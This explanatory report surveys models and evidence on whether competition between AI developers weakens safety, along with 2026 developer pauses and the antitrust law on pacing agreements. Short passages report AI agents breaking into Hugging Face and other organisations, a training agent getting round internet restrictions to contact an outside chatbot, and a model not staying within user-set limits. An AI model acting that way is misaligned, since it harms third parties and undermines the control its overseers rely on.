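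In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. The extra resources make a catastrophe less likely when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms put enough of them into safety, and more likely when there are more firms than that. A limit on computing power might therefore make a race between many firms safer but a race between a few firms more dangerous.

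The result about fragmentation assumes that total resources stay the same, so it fits a merger or a break-up better than the arrival of a newcomer with its own money. It also depends on how the model represents danger. Polborn's earlier solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached the opposite result. In its model, players choose how intensively to pursue an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is at risk if the activity passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional competitors make the players less reckless. The players do not have to divide a budget between speed and safety.

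### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI, each of which can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of safety research, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the more advanced firm's AI is above the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

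Suppose progress at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, and a rival at full speed lowers them by 10%. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each loses 10 percentage points of growth from its own progress but gets back 5 because its rival has slowed too. Slowing together therefore costs each firm 5 points a year, while a firm that slows alone loses 10. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, there are three possibilities:

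- Below 5% a year, only racing lasts. Slowing costs the firms more than the hazard does, even if they do it together.
- Between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can last. Each firm prefers to slow if its rival will do the same, but not if the rival will race regardless.
- Above 10%, only pacing lasts. A firm that is ahead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

The middle case resembles a trust dilemma. The threat of a race can keep both firms from speeding up, since each knows the other would do the same.

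In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard encourages restraint, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh let the leading firm reduce the danger. The hazard depends on the more advanced AI, so a leader that slows down keeps everyone safe until its rival catches up. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other firm's AI soon brings the danger back.

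Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because the firms have to slow down less. In the example, if the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the two dividing lines would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as AI moves further above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner (2025) that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, which would work against pacing.

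Even firms that are willing to pace may race if AI is already far above the threshold. A pause does not make existing models safe, so the firms would face a long wait for safety to catch up, with no growth and continued exposure to the hazard. Because they may prefer to carry on at that point, an agreement to slow down would be easier to sustain if they made it early.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard and where the safety threshold is, but no AI developer knows either. In their model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. In the example, they would race even at a hazard just under 5% a year, which amounts to an almost 40% chance of a disaster within ten years. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

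### The prize and the harm left to others

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the labs' hurry comes from competition for the prize. The model follows three labs through a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses what share to spend on making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

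A lab benefits from finishing early because it discounts later income and because finishing before its rivals improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Finishing first does not guarantee the prize, since a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning. The prize is three times the value each lab has without it. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all of this value for every lab.

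When the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that sets the same research share for every lab would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. Gan chooses the rule that is best for the labs jointly, without counting the interests of customers or the public.

Competition for the prize is one reason the labs go faster than this rule prescribes. The other is the hazard externality, Gan's term for the part of the danger from a lab's speed that falls on other labs. Suppose three labs each have $100 billion at stake, and one of them speeds up in a way that adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. This adds $1 billion to each lab's expected loss, or $3 billion in total, but the lab that speeds up counts only its own $1 billion.

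Gan expresses both forces as a hurdle, meaning how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard over the whole takeoff before a lab accepts it. A month of delay lowers the three labs' combined expected value by 0.25%, so together they accept it if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the reduction, so its hurdle is three times as high, at 0.75 points. If a prize is also at stake, a month of delay worsens the lab's odds of winning it, which lowers the lab's expected value by another 2.5%. Its hurdle is then 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 points.

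| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Without a contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality multiply each other's effect on risk, so the share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on which is removed first. Gan finds that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality is removed first, an average of 65%. In a version of the model where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44%, so the externality matters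 more than the prize.

The number of labs also has a large effect. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five, the labs put all their computing power except the 5% for safety into research, and the chance rises to 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach similar conclusions, although they divide a fixed pool of computing power among the labs and here each new lab brings its own.

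But these figures assume that total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the prize gives labs the strongest incentive to race when there are three of them, and labs may race less hard as more join. Overall risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five, the range Gan tested, because more labs are doing dangerous work.

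### What one careful lab achieves

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to 0.06%, the level it would choose under a common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to more safety and less speed gets its competitors to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. Gan finds that how rivals respond to a little restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each lab has without it, and speed up if it is less. Gan's baseline example is exactly at that boundary, so rivals respond only to a large slowdown. A pledge by all three labs to follow the common rule would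 not hold without enforcement, since each would gain by breaking it.

Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less if labs' speed is not also limited. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

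### Why Gan's figures are not forecasts

The 18 months and the 75% risk are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, and reflect its judgements about one possible future. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would choose to do so. The high hurdle of 8.3 points therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract developers to explain the assumed speed, if the other assumptions are right, and is not evidence that real developers race for a prize.

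No strength of contest can explain that speed if a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers found median risks of 5% to 10%, but these are not estimates for such a rapid takeoff.

The 69-month figure also depends heavily on the assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months, however slowly AI improves. By the end of the slow takeoff, each lab would have almost 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start, so even 0.06% of it would be enough for substantial research. If labs bought fewer chips because their products were barely improving, the takeoff would take much longer at the same research share. Gan also ignores what labs earn from customers during the takeoff and assumes that the danger ends with it.

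Changing the assumptions affects the numbers more than the direction of the results. When Gan lets the full-speed takeoff last 36 months instead of 18 and refits the contest model, the common rule still lowers the risk, from 75% to 4%.

### When knowing a rival's position helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public knowledge of capabilities could be more dangerous than private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that states compete harder when they discover their capabilities are close, and less when they discover they are far apart. Their model also adds luck to the race, so the state with the better performance usually wins but not always.

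The decisiveness of a race is how much a small lead matters. The table compares Armstrong and colleagues' version, in which any lead guarantees victory, with a less decisive race, in which a lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning. In both, the two sides know how far apart they are in capability and regard losing as no better than a disaster. The percentages are the chance of a disaster, calculated from the models' formulas.

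| Known gap in capability | Any lead wins | A lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | about 40% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% |

Luck makes evenly matched rivals more careful, because cutting precautions no longer guarantees victory. But it also gives a distant follower a reason to take risks, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. With a gap of 1, the leader takes every precaution in both versions of the race. In the less decisive version, the follower has a 22% chance of winning and takes few precautions, so all of the remaining risk comes from the follower.

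Whether public knowledge of rivals' positions is safer than secrecy depends on how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, close rivals who learn their positions become so reckless that secrecy is safer. In a less decisive race, secrecy may be more dangerous, because a weak side does not learn that it has little chance of winning and keeps taking risks. An early draft of the article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives an example in which public knowledge is more dangerous only if a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65% chance of winning.

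The leading AI developers have similar capabilities, so knowing each other's capabilities probably makes them compete harder if a small lead decides who wins. A small lead does not seem to decide who wins in the market for current models, since Anthropic grew very fast without having the top-ranked model. It might matter more in a race to build the first AI that can greatly improve itself.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge. But this result assumes that each side has a realistic idea of what its rival might be capable of. A side that overestimates its rival may hurry unnecessarily. The draft's example is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller urged a delay to check whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the American government put development ahead of safety, partly because it was uncertain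 about German progress.

Emery and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's technology can be dangerous too. Each side then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own, much as countries may leave others to cut carbon emissions.

A follower may also be able to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the follower is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, it holds back until it has caught up with the leader. In a more hostile rivalry, it might not wait.

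### Hidden progress and broken agreements

Rivals can also use what they know of each other to reward restraint and punish cheating, if they are able to respond to what they learn. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their precautions once, so a state that learns its rival's position cannot do this. Each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, but only if it notices when the other speeds up.

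In one version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a fixed delay. If the safety threshold rises at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly stops pacing gains the equivalent of three months' progress at full speed before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing, but it cannot undo the lead. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting.

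How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on the hazard. In the earlier example, with a discount rate of 15% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about two and a half months if the hazard is 5.1% a year, a year if it is 5.5%, and almost five years if it is 7%. Above 10%, the firms can keep pacing however long the delay is, and below 5% they won't pace even if there is no delay. Transparency about internal models therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

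This version assumes that an unreleased model earns nothing and endangers nobody. In practice, developers can use unreleased models in their own research, and one was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. A hidden lead may therefore be profitable and dangerous well before a release reveals it.

### If every lab published everything

Gan considers complete openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All the labs then work from the same frontier, so no lab can improve its odds of winning the prize through research, and the contest disappears.

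Sharing a frontier also removes the hazard externality. When the three labs work separately, one that finishes a month earlier adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by doing the same. When they share a frontier, a lab can finish a month earlier only if all three do, which adds the full hazard. Each lab therefore has the same reasons to slow down as the industry as a whole, and the average research share falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule. If only the contest were removed, the share would be 0.33%.

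Gan's model leaves out the fact that publication also helps developers speed up. In the model, three labs that pool their findings progress no faster than one lab working alone with the same research share. If pooling did make research faster, the labs would still have no reason to compete, but each finding would lead to more progress.

Gan presents complete publication as an ideal and lists several ways real openness falls short. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, any research it keeps private gives it a reason to hurry again, and foreign rivals can read what it publishes. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, so it leaves out the harm that criminals might do with published methods.

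Rivals might instead share only some of their knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In the paper's model, the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The agreement can hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses something if it breaks down. But if the rewards for being ahead are high, the agreement prevents a race only when the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

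## What evidence is there that competition weakens precautions?

Models of AI races assume that rivals who want the same prize will give up some safety for speed. Testing this requires many similar projects, some with rivals and some without, and a measure of how carefully people worked on each. Nobody has such data for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and all of them have competitors. Data from biology come much closer to what is needed.

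### Scientists racing to publish first

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. The scores measure the quality of the work, not the importance of the protein.

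The archive also records dates, so Hill and Stein could identify races, in which separate teams worked on the same structure at the same time. But these teams work in secret, so fear of a rival should make them hurry whether or not one exists. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how attractive each protein had looked before the project began. They used facts available at the time, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result.

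They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this scale with proteins at the 10th. The chance of a race was about 10% for the more attractive proteins and 6% for the others. Teams finished the more attractive ones about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took almost two years, and the resulting structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

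Difficulty alone does not seem to explain why structures of attractive proteins are of lower quality. Adjusting for the size of the protein reduced the difference in quality by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit as many different structures as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to worry about being first. If difficulty were the only cause, their quality should have fallen as steeply as other laboratories' did for attractive proteins, but it fell much less. The remaining gap, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition, is 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work.

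A more direct comparison gives Hill and Stein less support. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not noticeably worse. Hill and Stein explain that many teams feared a rival that did not exist, or had one they did not know about, which makes the comparison less informative. This is plausible, but it means their finding about quality depends on indirect methods.

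They also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some at random that another team was almost certainly doing the same work and others that this was very unlikely. Those told they had a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored about 3% lower on an index of the checks they planned to make. A survey of 8,237 scientists in ten fields gave broadly similar results. Competition therefore greatly shortened the time scientists expected to take but only slightly reduced the checks they said they would do, although some may not have wanted to admit that they would skip any.

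Other teams later repeated much of the poor work and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Someone can usually redo a rushed structure. People might be more careful if a mistake could kill them, so the size of the effect in biology is a poor guide to its size in more dangerous work.

### Inspectors who compete for customers

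Companies can also compete by being lenient. In many countries, private firms test cars for emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people, so a strict firm may lose customers to a lax one.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies vehicle inspections in Chile, where the government sets the number of firms in each area and the prices they may charge. Between 2013 and 2024, the government added firms to 13 local markets. The study uses 15 million inspections of older cars to follow the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived.

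When a competitor entered, cars became nearly ten percentage points more likely to pass inspection at existing firms. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so these firms failed about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, perhaps because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%. Road accidents did not increase, possibly because drivers notice bad brakes even when an inspector ignores them.

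*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) uses 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 stations in New York. It finds that stations with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. But Barahona and colleagues read the results as showing that an extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

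The two results are compatible if most of the damage comes with the first competitor. In Chile, the effect was strongest in markets that had previously had only one firm, and further competitors added little. Stations in New York already had many rivals. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect.

If AI development worked in the same way, one more frontier developer would make little difference, because there are already several. But in the race models from 2026, additional labs usually increase the danger. Inspection firms are not racing for a prize, so they are a better comparison for the safety features that AI customers dislike, such as filters that refuse legitimate requests along with dangerous ones.

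### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked them to play the role of technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which would be the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. An unsafe round also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the other player did. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds the winner had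 played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the maximum risk is 60% and the race lasts nine rounds, two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins and can expect about 103 points, while the other gets about 9. If both always choose unsafe development, they also tie but can expect only 27 points each.

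| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | How often players chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

Players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time overall. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and whether people who liked gambling would be less careful. Neither the level of risk nor a liking for gambling made a significant difference. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, added later, chose the unsafe option more often. This is unsurprising because, in that group, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect to earn slightly more than two who always chose the safe one.

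The result in the paper's title, that players who had fallen behind took more risks, is fragile and came from unplanned analyses. It applies to rounds after both players had made a safe choice. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about 5% of the time in one version of the analysis and about 11% in another. A simpler version, which does not separate rounds by what the players had just done, points weakly in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

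The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. In the simpler version, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, although both players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

The experiment cannot show that competition itself made people less careful, because every player had a rival and nobody developed the technology alone for comparison. The players also differed from companies. They could win only a few pounds, they decided within two minutes, and a setback hurt only themselves. A company has engineers who may object, and it may face lawsuits or regulators, but much of the harm from its product can fall on outsiders. The experiment is some evidence that risk-taking can spread from one competitor to another, but it cannot be used to estimate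 how often a real developer would take the risk.

### Accidents in earlier races

Official inquiries into accidents describe real organisations under pressure, but it is hard to tell how much competition was to blame. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch pad rehearsal. The United States was trying to land on the Moon before the end of the decade and before the Soviet Union. NASA's review board thought an electrical fault had probably started the fire. The crew had little chance of escape, because the cabin held pure oxygen under pressure and a lot of flammable material, and its inner hatch opened inwards.

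The Apollo 1 spacecraft showed signs of haste. The manufacturer delivered it with 113 significant planned changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 afterwards. But NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier, partly to save weight, and had used it on Mercury and Gemini flights without a fire. It did not class the rehearsal as hazardous, a mistake that probably had more to do with overconfidence than with the schedule.

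Three months later, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three uncrewed test flights before his had gone badly wrong. One spacecraft destroyed itself, a rocket exploded at the launch site, and the third spacecraft came back with a hole burnt in its heat shield. An unhurried programme might have had the same faulty parachute, but it would probably have flown another test before risking a cosmonaut. The Soviet Union had not sent anyone into space for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini crews. But Soviet leaders also liked spectacular flights near political anniversaries, so the pressure did not come only from the race.

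In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In 2020, the Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee reported five problems, listing pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo first. The others were faulty technical assumptions, concealment of information, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did work for the regulator, and Boeing's influence over the regulator.

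Competition affected the aircraft's design as well as its schedule. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. Boeing therefore had a reason to play down the new software. Like the Chilean inspectors, it was competing to give customers what they wanted. But Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo had no comparable crashes. Indonesian investigators also blamed the first crash partly on poor maintenance, a badly calibrated sensor and the crew's response.

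Governments hold inquiries after disasters, but seldom after hurried projects that go well. For example, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968, on only the second crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, partly because it feared that a Soviet crew would get there first. The mission succeeded and is remembered as bold. NASA also reached the Moon first despite flying no crews for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire, which shows that a competitor can pause and still win.

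### Developers' safety rules

The evidence on AI developers consists mostly of a few companies' announcements and journalists' reports about them. All similar companies have rivals too, so the next best comparison is to imagine how a developer would have behaved if competition had no effect on it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed. It also promised to announce any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

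A developer that did not care about winning might still want a clause like this. If criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model, a strict filter on one's own protects fewer people and still annoys honest customers. The promise about overall risk fits this explanation. But a rival's release also makes strict safeguards a greater commercial disadvantage, and the clause lets OpenAI respond to that too. Permission to relax safeguards is weaker evidence than an actual relaxation. OpenAI has since described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the rules may change again. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to revise them.

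In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. Citing people familiar with the process, it attributed the shorter testing to competitive pressure. In its coverage of OpenAI's new framework, The Decoder noted that the company was adding automated tests backed by more thorough reviews.

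Testing time might have fallen even without competition, because automated tests are faster and a model that differs only slightly from the last one may need less work. But if those were the reasons, testers should have been finding as much as before. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, and no one can repeat that by hand in a few days. The reports are therefore evidence of weaker precautions, but they come from a small number of mostly anonymous people, and OpenAI maintained that its testing was thorough enough.

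Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest case. Since 2023 it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If competition had no effect, the decision to pause would depend on how dangerous the model was and how good the safeguards were, not on how far behind other companies were.

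Anthropic may well believe that stopping alone would only leave the frontier to less careful companies. Acting on that belief would still be a response to competition, even if the motive is safety and not profit. The new condition is also hard to meet, because leads at the frontier have been short.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later in 2026, several developers did slow down, though no agreement or law required them to. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had breached three organisations during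 misconfigured tests.

These pauses count against the strongest version of the argument, in which competition prevents any developer from stopping. But a company without rivals would also have stopped after its AI broke into someone else's computers, and nobody can observe whether it would have stopped sooner or for longer. The pauses probably also set the companies back very little. At the frontier's recent pace, a company that lost two full weeks of progress would fall behind by about half a point on Epoch AI's index, which is less than the margin of error. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, so each lost less ground, and both released new top models in the first three days of September.

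OpenAI appears to have given up more later that month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

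Within days, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits users set. Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 was then leading Artificial Analysis's index, so OpenAI was behind on at least one prominent measure when it held the model back. Falling behind therefore does not always lead developers to take more risks.

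OpenAI might have held the model back even if it had cared only about sales, because businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. In such cases competition supports caution, because customers can go elsewhere, but only for dangers that customers notice and suffer from themselves. It would not have helped the people breathing the air in Chile. OpenAI was also facing a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and another accident could have been very damaging.

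Meta's delay is harder to interpret. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed launching a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Companies also delay models that are not good enough, and Meta had been behind the leaders since Llama 4.

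OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, about seven weeks after the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It may have fixed the problem in that time, or it may have felt unable to wait any longer while Anthropic and Google released new models. An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal test results for both models could help determine which explanation is right.

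## What does unequal AI capability mean for competition law?

OpenAI decided on its own to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which any company may lawfully do. If it had agreed with Anthropic and Google that all three would hold back their next models, the agreement might have been illegal. Competition law generally favours more rivals and forbids them to agree on how much they produce or how fast they improve their products. But in some theoretical models of the AI race, more rivals raise the risk of catastrophe and a shared limit on speed lowers it.

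A safety pact can look like a cartel from the outside. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training, and agree to train new models half as often, saving $5 billion each. A developer that slowed down alone would lose customers to the other, but after the agreement the customers have nowhere better to go, and may keep paying the same price for older models. Gan's common rule also resembles a cartel because it leaves out customers' interests, but it differs from an ordinary one because it is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

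### When slowing down together is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, whatever their motive. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

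Courts may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In the 1970s an association of American engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming that competition was harmful.

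Developers are less likely to break competition law if they work together on safety research but each set their own timetable. Lawfare discusses the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in 2025 without having to slow down.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, which a company can do without consulting its rivals. It also proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate, perhaps by limiting the computing power they use for training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law, as Americans call competition law.

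Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Google for triple damages, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that a waiver would be necessary, Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

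The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies that slow down for their own reasons have not agreed to anything, even if they watch each other. Amodei named no speed for the others to accept, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a slowdown. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 27 October the plaintiffs were still opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to split off its part of the case and take it to arbitration.

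### More room for safety in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen ways in which AI companies might cooperate and concluded that several could break this rule. Some of the proposals involve helping a competitor in order to end a race. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to start assisting it. Keeping that promise would remove one of the few competitors at the frontier.

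Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, points to the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The Commission fined them even though the agreement didn't fix prices or divide up customers. But the agreement made cars dirtier than they might have been, so the case is a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a pact to make AI safer.

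The Commission's 1999 decision on washing machines may be a better precedent. It allowed manufacturers with most of the European market to agree to stop making their least efficient machines, partly because lower pollution would benefit the whole of society. Article 101 permits a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. AI developers could argue that their customers would share in the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. They would find it harder to prove that the catastrophe was likely, or that a slower pace was necessary to prevent it.

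### What an exemption would change

People often use "exemption", "safe harbour" and "guidance" as if they meant the same thing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns against this because they give different degrees of protection. An American developer that wants to cooperate with its rivals has roughly four possibilities:

| Legal basis | What it could cover | What protection it gives |
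|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Anything Congress names, including pace | Bars federal and private lawsuits, and state ones if Congress says so |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Mainly joint research and production | Rule of reason, and single damages if the companies notify the government |
| Guidance, or a letter about a specific plan | Conduct the agencies consider lawful | Indicates what the agencies will do, but does not bind private plaintiffs |
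| Law that sets the limit itself | Pace, for every company it covers | Companies that obey it need no agreement |

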